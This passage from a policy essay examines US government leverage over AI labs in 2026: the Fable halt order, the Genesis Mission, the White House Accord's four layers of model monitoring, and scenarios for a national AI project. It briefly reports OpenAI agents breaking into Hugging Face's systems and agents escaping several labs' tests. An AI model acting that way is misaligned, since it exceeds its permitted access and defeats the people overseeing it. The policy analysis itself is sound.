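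The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which suggests that Anthropic was not its only concern that summer. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, but this is not clear evidence of favouritism because the models were at different stages. GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so officials could ask OpenAI to hold it back, whereas Fable already had users.

### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

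Earlier in June, Trump had signed an order creating voluntary 30-day federal reviews of new frontier models before release. The order formally requires very little of the companies.

Dean Ball argued two weeks after the Fable directive that approval had in effect become compulsory. His argument is persuasive, although the pressure does not come from the order itself, which does not penalize a company for refusing a review. It comes from the Commerce Department, which had just shown that it could take a model away from hundreds of millions of users with one letter. A developer deciding whether to skip the review has to consider the chance of receiving such a letter. Fable was offline for 18 days, less than the 30 days of waiting that a developer avoids by skipping the review. But Anthropic did not know on 12 June how long the halt would last, and withdrawing a product that customers already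 rely on does a company more harm than releasing it late.

Cooperating with the government did not protect Anthropic either. The company says it spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI institute and others before releasing it. If that is correct, companies have less reason to submit to a review, since passing one would not protect them from a later order. Stricter rules with a clear standard, such as the court test in Anthropic's draft bill, might suit them better.

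### The power to hurt and the power to direct

Both episodes show how quickly the US government can hurt a single company. Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post, six months before Lin's final ruling on it. In June, Anthropic obeyed a directive the day it arrived, despite considering it mistaken. Anthropic's lobbying and the former officials it employed did not prevent either decision.

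The government was much less successful at getting Anthropic to provide Claude without the two limits. Nine months after the demand, Michael was still complaining that Anthropic refused, and he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. In the meantime the military had kept using Claude, which CNBC reported had supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The Pentagon was therefore relying on a product that it had called an unacceptable threat in its own memo. Other parts of the government were seeking access to Mythos. A company that deals with several agencies with different needs can lose one and still bargain with the others.

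The June directive succeeded because it only required something to stop, and officials can easily check whether a model is offline. They would find it much harder to check whether an unwilling company had built the model they asked for, or built it as well as it could. The government's own lawyers made this point in court, arguing that even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms, it might secretly have trained its "moral and policy judgments" into the next version of Claude. They presented no evidence that Anthropic had ever done this, but if their fear was justified, neither a signed contract nor the Defense Production Act would have solved the Pentagon's problem.

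The threat may have influenced other companies more than it influenced Anthropic. Trade groups told Lin that their members feared the same treatment without any findings or hearing, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that it would discourage open debate about risks. If a lab now accepts "any lawful use" without argument, outsiders can't tell from its signature whether it agrees with the clause or wants to avoid what happened to Anthropic.

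## National AI programmes that depend on the companies

A single letter was enough to take Fable offline, but a government needs skilled people to build advanced AI. Some writers expect the United States to end up with a national AI project, a government-directed effort to build or secure advanced AI that relies on private companies for much of the work. Officials would set the goals and fund the work, so the government would nominally be in charge. But the companies would still know far more than the officials about what the models can do, and they might end up setting the goals themselves.

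The United States does not yet have such a project in full. The nearest is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. In autumn 2026 the White House added a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and a safety agreement with six technology companies.

### Who sets the Genesis Mission's goals

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes narrower work. It directs the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers and scientific datasets in one platform, train AI models for particular sciences and use AI agents to run experiments. It does not require the department to build a general-purpose model that would compete with the AI companies'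 own.

Officials formally set the goals. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields that included nuclear energy, biotechnology and quantum computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then reviewed and extended the list. Wright also had to work with Kratsios and David Sacks on the terms for bringing in companies. The Energy Department published 26 challenges in February 2026, and the list grew to 33 in July after other agencies joined, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

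On 18 December 2025, five weeks before Wright's deadline for the list, the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia signed, but Meta did not. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), each of the 24 organisations had either answered a public request for information or already worked with the department. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* quotes the head of Radical AI, a small signatory, as saying that the company "went back and forth" with officials to tailor its memorandum.

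Nvidia said its memorandum outlined the collaboration's priorities. Several of these, such as fission, fusion and quantum computing, were already in Trump's order. Others were closer to Nvidia's business, including open-source AI and digital twins, which are computer replicas of physical objects. In July Emil Michael said that the Pentagon was particularly interested in digital twins. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon got the idea from Nvidia, since the armed forces have simulated their equipment for decades.

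The programme's director, Darío Gil, ran IBM's research division before he joined the government in 2025, and IBM is one of the 24. His background may make him more inclined to see companies as natural partners. But the challenges mostly follow the duties of the agencies that proposed them. Designing weapons components faster, for example, is a task for the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories and doesn't obviously fit any AI company's product plans. The companies seem to have had more influence over how the programme pursues its goals than over which goals it chose.

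### Who owns the results

Trump's order left Wright to decide who would own inventions made under the programme. The decision so far covers research teams that win federal money. By July the department had made 278 awards worth $250 million, out of the $293 million it had set aside for such teams, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) lets a winning company or university keep the patents on what it invents. The government gets a permanent free licence, which covers using the inventions to develop AI models for science. This is close to the usual arrangement for federally funded research. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar, and the government owned the plant and the patents.

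Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) sets out two versions of the rules on data and models. In open projects the government has unlimited rights to whatever the team delivers, and the partners release their data and models under an open-source licence. In proprietary projects a company can keep curated data and model data confidential for up to five years. That is a long time in this field, as ChatGPT is less than five years old in December 2026. The partners negotiate between themselves who owns an AI model they make together.

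The department has real control over these teams. It pays only after it has accepted a piece of work, decides after six months whether a project should continue, and can end an agreement if the team misses a deadline. For two years after the work ends, companies also need its permission to share unpublished results with foreign-controlled firms.

None of this binds OpenAI or Anthropic under their memorandums. The two labs mainly give the programme access to their models, so the department has no payment to withhold if they fall short.

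### What the department could do without the companies

The Department of Energy owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and has decades of data from its laboratories. Slides it published in March show Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter in operation (Department of Energy, 2026). The newer machines on the list are partnerships: Lux with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia. Solstice is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, as many chips as xAI's first large data centre had when it opened in 2024. The department could train scientific models on such machines, and could probably train a capable general-purpose one if it could hire the people needed.

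For now, its researchers use the AI companies' models. Anthropic offered Claude and a team of engineers to build AI agents and connections to laboratory tools, according to EnergyNow (2025). OpenAI described its memorandum more cautiously, as an agreement to "explore opportunities" that built on models it had already installed in the national laboratories. Scientists reach the models through the department's Model Access Gateway. According to a demonstration video in July, they could choose a model and start work with "no waiting on procurement". OpenAI had asked in 2025 for faster approval of its tools for government use, though scientists would also have wanted less paperwork.

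The gateway also protects the department, because researchers can pick a different model if one lab withdraws or another president's order bars it. Tools that use open connection standards will work with the replacement, but instructions that Anthropic's engineers write for Claude may need rewriting. The loss of one supplier would be inconvenient, but the programme would be set back by years if it lost all the frontier labs at once.

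In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the programme's consortium, including computing credits, model access and some direct funding. By late November industry's commitments had risen to $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Federal agencies had promised more than $5 billion, so industry accounted for up to a third of the resources pledged.

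The industry figure probably overstates what the companies are giving up. Free use of a model costs a company only the computing, but the company can value it at the price customers pay. Scientists also get used to the tools they have. If the credits run out, the department will have to pay for a service that was free or withdraw that service from thousands of researchers.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil told FedScoop that partnerships mattered because "we are limited by funding". By rejecting the request, legislators keep control of the federal budget but make the programme depend more on gifts from the companies.

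### One page of promises

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

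1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Every report goes no further than the company's own board. Nobody has to tell the government anything, so officials would learn of a problem only if the company chose to share it. The board committee may not be very independent, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can decide who sits on its board.

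The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the Accord leaves open whether the commitments should become law "over time". The firm compares the Accord to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023.

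It is unclear who drafted the page, but some of it resembles what the companies had been proposing. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported its main proposals and that Sam Altman and Musk supported it.

| Proposed by a company in September | In the Accord |
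|---|---|
| Mandatory national rules (OpenAI) | Voluntary commitments |
| Outside evaluators embedded in the labs (Amodei) | An outside auditor or evaluator who reports to the board |
| Coordination on the pace of development (Amodei) | Regular meetings on standards, with no agreed pace |
| Global cooperation (Amodei) | Nothing |

The companies that wanted more got a weaker version of one proposal and part of another. Trump had already ruled out binding rules. According to Axios, he had said by 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

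A leading company publicly asked for regulation and the president refused. This fits poorly with a simple account of capture, in which companies resist rules and officials give way. The president was hostile to regulation before the request, and had remained so while two of the richest labs argued the other way.

But OpenAI's request may have been less demanding than it sounds. The company had wanted federal rules to replace state ones since 2025, and a national law can be weaker than the state laws it overrides. OpenAI also had little to lose by asking for a law that the president has ruled out. Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigned for light regulation. Other companies probably got what they wanted. Zuckerberg had suggested in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and the Accord includes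 no provision for a joint slowdown.

Regular meetings between rivals carry a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring. A president's approval does not by itself exempt competitors from antitrust law, so an act of Congress might have protected the companies better.

### Four officials and an unclear mandate

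Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and has replaced Sacks as the president's main adviser on AI. The other three leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

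The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027, a month after Democrats take control of Congress. The group will also use agencies' existing powers to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, found nothing in the published material that lets the Force enforce the Accord.

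Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and later chaired the investment firm Apollo Global Management, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He has never worked for an AI lab. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, he offered finance as an example to follow because regulators there had developed risk models with the industry.

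The SEC's experience with voluntary supervision is a warning for AI programmes that depend on the companies. In 2004 the agency let the largest American investment banks use their own risk models to calculate their safety margins if they volunteered for supervision, and five did. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had been sold in a hurry, and the other two had become regulated bank holding companies. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, closed the scheme and said it had become clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". The banks' models were not the only cause of the crisis, but supervisors had relied on the banks' own estimates of how much they could lose.

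Each of the four leaders has another job with competing demands. Michael buys AI for the military and was still in dispute with Anthropic in November. Kupor came from an investment firm with stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Clayton's agencies work largely in secret, which is why Dean Ball warned in June against moving AI oversight into intelligence agencies. None of the four runs the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models.

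Ferguson has the sharpest conflict. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Ferguson therefore oversees an investigation of the companies whose lead over foreign rivals the Force is supposed to protect. If the companies' regular meetings raise antitrust questions, his commission may have to judge meetings that the president arranged.

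The inquiry is still some evidence against capture, since a captured commission would be unlikely to have opened it. It could equally become a means of pressure, because companies under investigation have a reason to keep the White House happy. If the companies knew about the inquiry, some may have signed the Accord partly for that reason. Whether the commission brings a case, and against whom, will be better evidence than the opening of the inquiry.

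### When the government owns shares

In June 2026 Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, and Sacks warned him against nationalisation. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), summarising a Financial Times article, mentions reports that the administration had discussed taking shares in leading AI companies. Neither account describes a completed deal. There is a precedent, since the government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. Intel later joined the Genesis Mission.

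An overseer that owns part of a lab loses money when the lab's value falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab is worth $1 trillion and officials find a dangerous flaw in its newest model. Withdrawing the model would prevent expected damage of $4 billion but cut the lab's value by $50 billion. Most of that loss would come from customers moving to rival labs, so the country as a whole would lose little. Officials with no stake in the lab should therefore withdraw the model.

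If the government owned 10 per cent of that lab, withdrawing the model would cost the Treasury $5 billion on paper, more than the $4 billion of damage prevented. An official who compared the two figures would leave the model on sale. If the stake were below 8 per cent, the same official would withdraw the model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

If the government bought 10 per cent of every lab, its losses on one would be balanced by gains on the others, and it would have no reason to favour a particular company. But a safety rule that took 1 per cent off the value of labs worth $3 trillion together would cost the Treasury $3 billion, and officials would have that kind of loss in mind whenever they considered a general rule. Sacks had a similar conflict on a smaller scale because he held hundreds of technology investments.

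Owning shares in a lab gives the government an interest in that particular company, and a president can announce a rising share price as an achievement. The Treasury already has an interest in the labs because it takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, but it collects that tax from whichever company wins the customers. In the example, most of the lost tax revenue would therefore come back from the rivals.

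Government shareholdings in AI labs also weaken the remedy in Laffont and Tirole's model, in which Congress wants to know the truth and pays officials enough to report it. A government that owns part of a lab has less reason to want bad news about it, so it has less reason to reward officials who report it.

The government took a financial interest in Intel without a board seat or any special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The deal therefore lacks the best justification for ownership, which is that a shareholder with a board seat would learn things an outside regulator never hears.

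The government can acquire a financial interest in a company's sales without buying shares. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in December 2025, he said that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the sales. The officials who decide on export licences therefore work for a government that would earn money from each approval. The chips had not shipped by the following May, so the arrangement had brought in little money.

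### If the labs steered a national project

People who expect the labs to steer a national project usually point to officials' lack of knowledge. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a joint committee of officials and company executives comes to oversee the leading lab's AI. Officials on such a committee would have votes but would depend on the executives and their staff to explain what they were voting on.

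A government can have this problem even when it owns the laboratory. In 1978 President Carter was working towards a complete ban on nuclear tests. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the government-owned laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, told him that the weapons could not be relied on without testing. Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos director, later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. Agnew had an interest in saying so, and military leaders and many senators also opposed the ban. Even so, Carter could not easily check the directors' technical claim, because no other Americans designed nuclear weapons.

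The European Commission needed the large AI developers to sign its code of practice, and the experts drafting the code moved discrimination to its list of optional risks after Google and Microsoft had asked for the change. The American testing centre also depends on the companies, because it relies on agreements that a lab could decline to renew.

The Genesis Mission gives less support to this view, because the department knows more about fusion and materials than the AI companies do and can tell whether a model has helped with a physics problem. But in a project to build the most powerful general-purpose model, officials would have to ask the companies what to build next, how much computing it needed and whether the result was safe enough to use, and they would have few independent ways to check the answers.

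### If the state steered it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that the state would take control. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought it absurd to leave such a weapon to a start-up, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the labs to join more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work for the Pentagon, and their leading researchers to move to secure sites. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment firm that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in people believing that it will matter this much.

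*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts a more gradual change, in which the government adds controls on the labs as it becomes more worried but avoids taking them over. The June 2026 directive on Fable and the reviews of new models look more like this than like Aschenbrenner's project.

The state could use contracts, secrecy and coercion. Contracts work well when officials can recognise success, such as when a Genesis team delivers a promised result. They work less well for qualities like safety, which a lab can appear to deliver without doing so.

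Secrecy would stop the labs from going to the newspapers as Anthropic did in February, but it would also shut out the academics, advocates and reporters who now catch the companies' mistakes. Congress would hear mainly from the project's managers and the companies working for them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. No law does the same for AI, though the patent terms for Genesis teams already allow government secrecy orders.

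The administration's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 showed that coercion works better for stopping a model than for getting one built. A national project could also make the state the labs' only customer. The labs could then hardly refuse the work, but officials would still find it hard to judge whether it was done well.

It is too early to tell whether Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, because the dates he gave have not arrived. The intelligence chief now leads federal AI policy, which is consistent with the forecast. But the president prefers companies to police themselves, and Congress has refused the $1.2 billion that the White House wanted for AI and quantum research, a tiny fraction of what the project Aschenbrenner described would cost.

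### If one company's allies steered it

A third possibility is that officials friendly to one company would use the state against its competitors. The government would look strong because it was giving orders, and most of the industry would look weak, but it would not be clear from this who was benefiting.

The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI, made hours after it cut off Anthropic in February 2026, is the best evidence for this. But no published document shows that OpenAI asked for Anthropic to be excluded, and the administration has been hard on OpenAI too. The FTC, for example, is investigating both companies.

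Musk had more direct influence than any other lab owner. In early 2025 he held a White House post and led an effort to cut the federal workforce while running xAI. He left at the end of May. Within a week he and Trump were insulting each other in public, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. They later reconciled, and Musk spent heavily on Republicans in 2026. Such an alliance is valuable while it lasts, but a company could not plan a national project around it because it depends on one president's mood.

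Huang's relationship with Trump has survived more, including a scandal in which he lost his job for 11 days. But Nvidia sells chips to all the leading American labs, so it gains more from having many competing customers than from one of them winning.

The Genesis Mission is also hard for a single company to dominate. Its researchers can choose among several models, and the department requires that anything made for the programme work with different makers' hardware and software. Six competitors signed the Accord, and their disagreements give officials a second opinion on most technical claims.

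A merged project would remove that protection. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that merging the Western efforts to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most things a person can, would concentrate power in very few hands, while its benefits for security and for the race with China are uncertain. They lean against a merger. Aschenbrenner would answer that several private labs cannot keep their secrets from foreign spies, and that a race between them leaves nobody time to be careful. Both points are serious. The agents that escaped from several labs' tests in 2026 suggest that competition has not produced good security.

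Hegseth could not have replaced Anthropic so easily if there had been only one project. With a single project, the government would also have to choose its managers, probably from the labs, and every lab would have reason to lobby for its own people.
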